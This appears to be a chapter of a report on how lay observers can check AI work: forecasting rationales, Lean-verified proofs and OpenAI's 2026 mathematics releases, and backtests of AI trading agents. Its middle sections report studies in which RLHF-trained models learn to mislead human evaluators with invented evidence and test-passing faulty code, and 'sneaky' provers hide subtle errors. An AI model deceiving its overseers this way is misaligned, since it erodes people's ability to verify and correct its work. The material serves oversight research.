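### Cues that point both ways

Before modern language models were available, researchers looked for signs of skill in forecasters' writing. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile within about three months. One forecaster wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. The second forecaster used a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such events happen.

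The researchers trained a program to detect comparison classes from words such as "last", "average" and "between". Among 485 forecasters in a 2019 tournament, the use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18, compared with 0.12 for rationale length. In the older IARPA data, the correlation for comparison classes was 0.32. Good forecasters also acknowledged conflicting considerations more often, in sentences that used words like "however".

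Forecasters' own accounts of their method were less informative. In the last season of the older tournament, people ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Ticking the box correlated at 0.15 with accuracy, less than half the correlation for the program's assessments of the same people's texts. An overseer who asks a forecaster whether it considered base rates should therefore also look for the base rate in its rationale.

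Zong and colleagues compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters in their sample from an online forecasting site. The best wrote longer justifications, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks against 47 for the worst. They expressed more uncertainty, used less emotional language, quoted outside sources more often and talked more about the past. Their texts were also harder to read, which is a disadvantage for lay observers. The researchers' programs correctly separated the best from the worst about 70% of the time using only the text, and about 65% of the time when the groups covered nearly everyone.

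The best of their programs, using only each person's first justification, picked 100 people, 67 of whom were in the more accurate half of all forecasters. Picking 100 people by the score of their first forecast, which requires waiting for the outcome, yielded 62 from that half.

Single forecasts were even harder to classify. Zong and colleagues compared each stock analyst's better predictions of company earnings with the same analyst's worse ones. Accuracy in telling them apart fell to about 60% for the simpler programs and ranged from 64% to 71% for the strongest.

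More importantly, expressed uncertainty was an inconsistent cue. Skilled forecasters expressed more of it than unskilled ones, but the analysts' accurate predictions contained fewer uncertain statements than their inaccurate ones. Both can be true if good forecasters are generally cautious but drop the caution when they have solid evidence. The two results also come from different fields, and the earnings data cover only 19 analysts. But if the pattern holds, a reader who sees a hedged rationale from an unknown source can't tell whether the hedging signals a careful forecaster or a weak forecast.

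### When a language model writes the reasons

All of these studies used rationales written by people, whose writing reflects their effort and knowledge. A person who cites six past elections must have either looked them up or made them up. A language model can cite them in seconds, at any length, to support any probability. The link between good reasons and good forecasts in human writing may therefore be missing from a model's rationales.

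The IARPA tournament provides a small preview, because it told some forecasters that it would judge them by how well their rationales followed the training guidelines. The earlier study by Karvetski and colleagues estimated what this and three other conditions added to length and accuracy:

| Condition | Extra words per rationale | Gain in standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training in probability | 16 | 0.09 |
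| Working in a team | 9 | 0.18 |
| Being a superforecaster | 26 | 0.23 |
| Being judged on rationales | 21 | 0.04 |

After an adjustment for length, all four conditions increased the use of comparison classes by about the same small amount. Yet teamwork improved accuracy more than four times as much as judging people on their rationales did. When writers know what the judges want, they supply it, and the forecasts improve much less than the reasons. (The organisers selected superforecasters for their accuracy, so the figure for them isn't the effect of a treatment.)

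Karvetski and colleagues found something similar among 413 newcomers in the same tournament, about half of whom were randomly assigned to receive the training. The trained group wrote longer rationales with more facts and statistical reasoning, but was not significantly more accurate. This is only weak evidence that the markers can improve without a gain in accuracy, because the sample was small and training did help in the larger analysis above.

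An AI developer could go much further, since scoring all 55,463 rationales cost about $400 in 2025, or less than a cent each. A system could write a hundred rationales for the same forecast, score them all and show the user the best one, without making the forecast any more accurate. Readers' ratings are just as easy to game, since length and a factual tone predict so much of them. A model could even produce a match between reasons and probability, the most useful pattern for single forecasts, by starting from the number and writing reasons to fit.

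Language models can differ in how persuasively they justify the same decision, as a study of older models found. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to choose the better of two short arguments on a controversial topic and to justify the choice. Crowd workers then compared the rationales, but only for pairs of arguments on which all the models had made the same choice, so every rationale for a pair defended the same decision. They found some models' rationales more persuasive than others'. Llama2-70B-chat ranked highest, ahead of GPT-4, which was generally more capable. Rationales were more persuasive if they also explained what was wrong with the rejected argument, and the researchers could make a model more persuasive by telling it which features to include.

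These were matters of opinion with no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether readers would accept a wrong forecast. But it does show that a model's skill at justifying a choice is separate from its skill at making one, and that an instruction can improve the justification without improving the choice. Models have improved a lot since then, and current ones are surely better at both.

AI-written reasons could still be informative if the system actually uses them to reach its forecast. A wrong base rate in the rationale would then be a sign of a bad forecast, as it is with people. Because a model can write fluently about a launch that never happened, an observer may do best to check individual claims, such as whether North Korea's last launch really was in 2017, rather than judge the overall quality of the text. However, checking facts doesn't settle how much weight each one deserves,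 and a selection of true facts can support almost any probability.

An experiment could measure how much readers learn from such rationales. The system would write one rationale for its actual forecast and another, of the same length, for a number 30 points away, and readers would choose between them. The researchers would know immediately which rationale defended the altered number. If the system's forecasts are well calibrated, about 36 resolved questions would be enough to expect a significant difference in Brier scores between the original and altered forecasts. If readers chose correctly only about half the time, they would be learning nothing from the rationales.

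If readers spotted the planted errors, that result would be harder to interpret. A model may write slightly worse reasons when it argues for a number it didn't arrive at, and readers could learn to notice that. When the model makes a real mistake, it writes its reasons in the ordinary way, so the same readers may still miss it.

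## Proofs, solutions and programs that a computer can check

A proof is right or wrong regardless of later events, so scoring it doesn't involve the luck that makes a single forecast hard to score. A computer can also check a proof completely if someone writes it in a suitable language, which provides an exact answer key even for results that no person could have found. But the computer checks a formal version of the claim, and people still have to judge whether that version means what they think it means.

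### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements together with their proofs. Here is a complete example, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
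```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The first three lines are the statement that if *a* is twice some whole number *k*, and *b* is twice some whole number *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice some whole number *n*. The last three lines are the proof, which takes *k* and *m* from the two conditions and uses *k* + *m* as the required *n*. To show that this *n* works, the proof replaces *a* with 2*k* and *b* with 2*m*, then uses the rule that 2(*k* + *m*) equals 2*k* + 2*m*.

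Lean expands these short instructions into a longer proof in which every step follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. If the proof used *k* + *m* + 1 instead, the two sides of the equation would differ by 2 and Lean would reject the proof.

Users have to trust the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that versions of it exist in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Users also have to check that an author hasn't cheated by writing "sorry" in place of part of a proof, or by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part. Lean warns about "sorry" and can list the axioms behind any theorem. Even a reader who knows no mathematics can rule out both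 kinds of cheating by comparing that list with Lean's three standard axioms.

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A rejection is much weaker evidence that an argument is wrong, because Lean also rejects arguments that skip a step every mathematician would consider obvious. A proof without Lean code may also be valid.

### A correct proof of a different statement

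If the example used real numbers instead of whole numbers, the theorem would be true of any two numbers and would have nothing to do with evenness, since every real number is twice some real number. Lean would still accept a proof of it, and the author could still call it "sum_even", because the name has no effect on the check.

Other faults are harder to see. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. A long theorem whose conditions contradict one another is likewise true only because nothing can satisfy them. Some of Lean's conventions also surprise newcomers. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0.

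OpenAI released ten major results with Lean proofs in the summer of 2026. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that the Lean proofs alone did not show that the results proved what they asserted. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) wrote that people can use formal checking to learn whether they implemented what they wrote down, but not whether they wrote down the right thing. The same reader expects easily produced proofs to reduce this problem, because people can revise a statement and quickly get a new proof.

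A written proof can also cause confusion if it differs from the one the computer checked. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model found the solution in about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even so, a mathematician who checked the paper line by line would be checking a different argument from the one Lean accepted.

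Experts can also disagree about how much a theorem achieves. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the official description of the prize problem requires this kind of existence proof to establish certain properties as well, which OpenAI has not done. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, calls the result a "very important milestone". Running Lean again can't settle Woit's objection, because it is about what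 the theorem says.

Old, precisely defined problems are much easier in this respect. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read, but the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day. People only have to read the statement, which takes a few lines because Lean's shared mathematical library already contains the definitions.

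### Matching answers and hidden tests

Most benchmarks in mathematics and programming use answer keys that require less work. *Answer matching* compares only the final answer with a known one. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and passes. If an observer rejects that solution because the method is nonsense, the verdict counts as a false rejection under answer matching.

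For programs, the usual key is a set of *hidden tests*: inputs with known outputs that the program's author has not seen. If a program is wrong on a share *f* of inputs and the tests are independent random inputs, the chance that it passes all *n* tests is

$$(1-f)^n$$

A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has an 86% chance of passing three random tests and a 17% chance of passing 34. Real faults often appear only on unusual inputs, such as an empty list, so random testing may take much longer to find them.

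A proof checker can cover every input at once by verifying a proof that the program meets a *specification*, a formal description of what it should do. The specification has the same weakness as the statement of a theorem. For example, if the specification for a sorting program is only "the output is in ascending order", a program that discards the list and returns an empty one satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

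### How well people check proofs

People are not very good at checking ordinary written proofs. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight mathematics undergraduates four student-written arguments for the theorem that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*. Only one argument was a valid proof of the theorem. Another was a correct proof of the converse, that *n*² is a multiple of 3 whenever *n* is.

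At first, the students judged 46% of the arguments correctly, about the same as guessing. By the end of the interview they judged 81% correctly, although the interviewer had only asked them to reread the arguments and reflect on them. Eight students are too few for precise figures, but the improvement suggests that hurried readers' verdicts understate how well people can judge arguments.

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 18 undergraduates and 12 mathematicians as they judged short arguments. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently to work out why each line followed from the one before. But the mathematicians disagreed about whether some of the arguments were valid.

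*On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports the same disagreement in a larger study. In it, 109 research mathematicians were asked whether a single argument in undergraduate calculus was valid. About a quarter judged it valid and the rest invalid, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most who accepted it kept their verdict after hearing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. The mathematicians seem to have had different standards for how much a proof may leave out.

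A panel of mathematicians therefore can't reliably judge whether a borderline argument is correct. To test lay readers, researchers would do better to plant a definite error in a correct proof, or to use claims that have been proved or disproved in Lean.

### Solutions that readers could not follow

An AI system's training affects how hard its solutions are to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, solved each question in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible.

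The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions from various stages of training, with 45 seconds for each. Every reader saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, received no feedback and was paid for completing the work regardless of their verdicts. The researchers excluded four readers who did no better than chance, then compared accuracy across the models. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), readers made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers as on less optimised solutions.

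The answer key may have exaggerated this effect. The researchers told readers to judge the solution rather than the final answer, but scored their verdicts by whether the final answer was correct. A reader who reasonably rejected a page of gibberish ending in the right number was therefore marked wrong. The time limit also matters, since long solutions are harder to finish reading in 45 seconds. Still, a real overseer with many decisions to approve would face both problems.

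To make solutions easier to check, the researchers used a *prover-verifier game*. In each round, they first trained the verifier, a small model with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover, a large model, in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and the "sneaky" prover earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so old tricks stopped working.

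Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover's accuracy had improved about half as much as it did with training only for correct answers. The researchers call the lost half a *legibility tax*. Encouragingly, text that a small model can check is also easier for people to check. But the sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, and people seemed to catch fewer of them. That second result comes from a pilot with ten readers who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

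The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were hard to read. A method that depends on a suitable size gap between prover and verifier may need constant adjustment as models improve.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the tax by training one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right, the solver and translator together got 56.9%, and a model trained with a version of the older method got 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

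Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. They used small, old models, and they note that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing. Separating the solver from the translator also has a drawback for oversight, because the translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong and so may write a clear argument for a false conclusion. The explanation also need not describe how the solver reached its answer. This is a problem if the reader only finds the explanation plausible, but not if it is a valid proof, which can be checked without knowing how the answer was found.

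### Wrong answers that became easier to accept

Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to detect.

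In one task, 35 experienced readers saw which of two answers a model had chosen to a question about a long passage, along with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the verdicts on model outputs from before and after training.

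Few human ratings of programs were available, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark instead of for human approval. This imitated the students fairly well, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Passing the two tests correlated at 0.59 with a student's verdict, compared with 0.63 between the verdicts of two students. The full answer key had an average of 34 tests per problem.

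| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Wrong verdicts overall, before | Wrong verdicts overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

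The models barely improved at the tasks, but the rate at which readers accepted wrong answers rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, counting only the items that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes for both sets of answers, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

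After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for the problem, but it passed all of the evaluator's tests because it had the kind of faults that people's tests miss. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and usually failed the evaluator's first test.

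A reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true.

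Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, using complete stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and rewards no longer rose without a rise in accuracy. With the shortened stories and the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as rewards rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. For the programs, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

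They did not repeat the human study, and their criticism does not affect its main finding that people accepted more wrong answers when a model had learned to sound right without being able to learn what was right. It is much less clear that ordinary training on human approval produces such a model. The risk probably remains where raters lack the information to tell true from false, as lay observers usually do.

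### Seven questions with no correct answer

Newer models that have had no special training can also mislead readers. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, gave ten undergraduate questions about digital circuits to models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. For each question, 24 students who had taken or were taking a course on the subject compared two models' answers and said whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. No model matched the official solution on seven of the questions, yet the students called an incorrect answer correct in 68% of their judgements on those seven.

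The figure is less shocking given that three of the four options meant endorsing at least one wrong answer, so someone who chose at random would have made the same mistake 75% of the time. The students did only slightly better than that, but the form of the question may have pushed them towards naming a winner. They also knew which model had written each answer and had picked the pair themselves, so a brand's reputation could have influenced them.

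The seven questions measure only false acceptance, because no model answered any of them correctly. The answer key is also a weakness, because an AI model graded the answers against the official solutions, and a single wrong transition counted as failure. That strictness suits circuits, where one wrong transition can break the device, but students may have judged whether the explanation was mostly right.

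The models typically erred by describing a standard textbook circuit instead of the one in the diagram. Their explanations could sound clear and confident, and be correct for the textbook circuit. Readers could have caught the mistake by tracing a few steps of the actual diagram, but this is slow, and a familiar explanation gives them little reason to do it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on open mathematical problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. About 42% of the main results came with Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In November, the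 Xena Project, a blog about Lean, put the share at about 45% of the papers, which leaves roughly 400 without a computer-checked proof.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) invalidated a central argument and a construction that two related papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct claims. According to Infobae, Scientific American credits outside experts with finding the significant error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributes the discovery of the problems to an internal audit.

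Lean is very good at catching sign errors, because the faulty step would not follow from the one before it. Any later theorem that relied on that step would fail as well. An expert can also find such an error, given enough time and a reason to look at the right line. A lay reader has almost no chance, because they can't follow the argument and the wrong sign doesn't look out of place.

Even specialists found the release hard to read. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, called the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of their favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Deleting bad writing from strangers is usually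 sensible, but here it could mean discarding a correct proof.

Lay readers could still have checked whether a paper came with Lean code, whether Lean accepted it and which axioms it used. They could also have compared some claims with their descriptions in the press. One manuscript shows that no zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part above 7/8, while the Riemann hypothesis puts the real part of every relevant zero at exactly 1/2. A reader can tell from those two facts that the manuscript proves something weaker than the hypothesis, without following the argument.

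A theorem's importance is harder for outsiders to judge, and Lean cannot check it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field, number theory. He found seven of interest, and only one with a formal check. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. A system that chooses its own questions could produce many correct theorems that nobody needs.

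Accepting everything would score well here, as in the earlier example of 100 decisions. Someone who accepted all 722 papers without reading them would have been right about 97.6% of them, even if the 14 revised papers count as faulty along with the three withdrawn ones, as long as no other errors are found. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the papers to prove correct or fixable. He also expects errors, some perhaps serious, in the more than half that Lean has not checked.

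A more careful lay reader could accept only papers with a Lean proof whose formal statement an expert has compared with the claim. This rule would keep out nearly all faulty proofs, but if 95% of the roughly 400 unchecked papers are sound, the reader would reject about 380 sound papers to avoid 20 unsound ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The company has said it will keep adding Lean proofs to the collection, and each new proof lets readers accept another sound paper without following its argument.

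## Trading strategies tested on past and later prices

A trading strategy's profits over a year or two are mostly luck, unlike a proof checker's answer. Someone deciding whether to let an AI system trade with their money usually sees only what the system would have earned in the past. Researchers can easily inflate those past earnings without meaning to, and it can take decades for later prices to show whether the person decided well.

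### From past prices to a Sharpe ratio

A *backtest* tests a trading strategy on past prices. The researcher picks some assets and a past period, and gives the strategy an imaginary account. At each decision date, a program supplies the strategy with the information that existed at the time and records its orders. The program fills the orders at the next price a real trader could have got, subtracts trading costs and moves to the next date. For example, in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) gave AI agents $100,000 each, let them decide after the close of every fifth trading day and filled their orders at the next day's opening prices.

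The result is a daily record of the account's value, which researchers usually boil down to a *Sharpe ratio*. This is the strategy's average excess return, meaning its return above that of a safe investment such as government bills, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. With daily figures, the annual ratio is

$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}$$

where *μ* is the average daily excess return, *σ* its standard deviation and *q* the number of trading days in a year, about 252. An average of 0.02% a day with a standard deviation of 0.63% gives a ratio of 0.5. That is about 5% a year above the safe return, with a standard deviation of 10%. Borrowing money to double every bet would double both numbers and leave the ratio unchanged, so the ratio doesn't reward people for simply taking more risk.

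Trading costs can take a large share of the profit. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, cite a backtest in which one AI system's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 once costs were included.

A measured Sharpe ratio is also very noisy. According to Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, its standard error after *y* years is about 1 divided by the square root of *y*. If a strategy's true ratio is 0.5, the expected result reaches the usual 95% threshold of 1.96 standard errors when

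$$y = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 15$$

With 15 years of data, the strategy would pass the threshold only about half the time, and it would need about 31 years to pass 80% of the time. Recording returns every hour instead of every day doesn't help, because the error depends on how many years the data covers. In the results that Wang started from, the 95% interval for a single run's ratio was typically 3.9 wide, which is what the formula predicts for one year of data.

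### The best of many worthless strategies

The 15-year figure assumes that the researcher tried only one strategy. In practice, researchers try many versions and show investors the best one, and Bailey and colleagues worked out how good it will look by luck alone. If *N* independent strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best of them is expected to show, on one year of data, a ratio of about

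$$(1-\gamma)\,z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right)$$

where *γ* is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718 and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, as in the formula for *d'*. For 100 strategies, the two values of *z* are 2.33 and 2.68, so the answer is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. Dividing by the square root of the number of years gives the figures for longer backtests:

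| Worthless strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 1.46 | 0.84 |

After 15 years, the best of 100 worthless strategies still looks better, on average, than a single strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5. A significance test doesn't help if it doesn't account for how many strategies were tried. Each worthless strategy has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly profitable, but the chance that at least one of 100 does is 92%.

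Bailey and colleagues showed how easily this happens with a strategy that trades once a month. They generated about four years of random daily prices, then tried 8,800 combinations of the day to enter, how long to hold, when to cut losses and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best combination entered on the 11th business day and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and by a standard calculation there was less than a 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. The prices contained no pattern, but a researcher who found such a rule in real data could probably think of a reason for it.

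Investors can correct for this only if they know how many strategies the researcher tried, and Bailey and colleagues say that researchers almost never report that number. With five years of data, 45 independent attempts are enough to expect a best Sharpe ratio of 1 from luck alone. A lay observer can ask how many strategies were tried without understanding any of them, and an impressive backtest means little if the researcher can't answer.

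Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, tested how well backtests predict later performance. They used 888 algorithms that people had written and backtested on Quantopian, an online platform. Each had at least six months of later performance data. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16. The more backtests a person had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest, as the theory predicts. A machine-learning model combining many backtest features explained 17% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.41.

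Six months of later prices are also very noisy, which limits how high any of these correlations could go. Over six months, luck adds a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the algorithms' ratios. If their true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, even those true ratios would have a correlation of only 0.58 with the results. Luck in the later period explains part of the weak relationship, but probably not most of it.

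Researchers often try to avoid the problem by designing a strategy on one half of the past data and testing it on the other, but they already know what happened in both halves. The Economist (2015) gives the example of a strategy that avoids bank stocks in 2007 and 2008, and reports the finance researcher Campbell Harvey's view that the only true test is whether a strategy works in future. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of prices, which could not have influenced the design. For the same reason, a fair test of an observer's verdict uses prices from after the verdict.

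### Information from the future

Backtests of AI systems have a further problem called *leakage*, in which a model's inputs or training data contain the outcomes it is supposed to predict. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leaks through the inputs from leaks through the model's weights. Researchers can prevent the first kind by reconstructing exactly what people knew on each date, but even careful cleaning of the test data does not remove the second.

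An input can leak later information into a backtest even if it is only a few minutes too late. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, which pairs a 16:05 headline with that day's 16:00 closing price. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data: buy a stock for a day after good news about its earnings, and bet against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang used each headline's publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07%. All the apparent profit came from headlines published after the close, and the other trades lost money on balance.

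The choice of stocks can also leak information about the future. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today, but nobody in 2020 could have known which companies would still be large in 2026. An equal investment in all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Xu and colleagues found a similar fault in a system called FinCon, whose designers considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined. In their review of 18 studies of AI trading, no study fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, trading costs or selection among many versions.

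Researchers can automatically check whether later prices or news leak into an agent's inputs. Wang's check replaces all prices and headlines after a certain day with random ones and looks for any change in the agent's inputs before that day. When Wang planted 48 leaks, the original version missed 12 because it tested days when the agent made no decision. It caught all 48 once Wang moved the tests to decision days.

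No such check can detect what a model has memorized. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance. Any backtest of this model on 2022 prices therefore partly measures what it has memorized.

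### AI traders before and after their training cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data officially ended in October 2023. They compared the agents' performance in six months of 2021 and in the second half of 2024, chosen because the market rose by about 13% to 14% in both. In the later period, the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower.

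Memory is a plausible cause, since GPT-4o and two other models averaged between 85% and 93% on different kinds of questions about past prices and market events. But Xu and colleagues point out that a fall in performance after the cutoff can't by itself prove memorisation, because market conditions also change. Two periods with the same overall return can still suit different strategies. The five agents also used the same model and traded the same group of stocks, so their results are far from independent. Ordinary overfitting could add to the drop if the designers tuned their agents on earlier prices.

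Li and colleagues also altered the news, prices and indicators given to the agents, and found that 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This could be because the agents recalled the outcomes, or because they gave little weight to the altered inputs for some other reason.

Wang found that a model can remember a period without profiting from the memory. Agents traded the same periods twice, once with real company names and dates and once with both disguised. Real names raised returns by an average of 1.3 percentage points, but mostly because the agents held more stock. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with the names than without them, though a different prompt might have led the model to use what it remembered.

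Wang analysed 91 runs of six models in 2020, 2022 and 2026. To separate skill from exposure to the market, Wang calculated each run's *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what the agent would have earned by holding the market and a few common types of stock in the same proportions. Without this adjustment, holding cash in a falling market could be mistaken for skill. In 2022, when the index fund lost 18.6%, all six models lost less on average, but they had kept much of their money in cash.

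None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but an alpha below about 14% a year would usually have been too small to detect in a single run. Averaging the runs gives a more precise estimate of −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' individual trades also did about as well as trades in random stocks from the same sector on the same day. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reports similar results for other agents, where one model had almost no stock-picking skill and the rest did worse. Wang's models were small or mid-sized, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would trade.

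Live trials rule out leakage because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. Wang reports that one of them, LiveTradeBench, ran for 50 days. Over 50 trading days, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 2.2, so a measured ratio would have to be about 4.4 to be distinguishable from zero. Researchers also can't rerun the same days with a newer model. Backtests that use only prices from after the training cutoff have a similar limitation, because each new model has a later cutoff, which leaves less data to test it on.

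A single run of each model isn't enough to rank them reliably either. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

### The same leaks in forecasting tests

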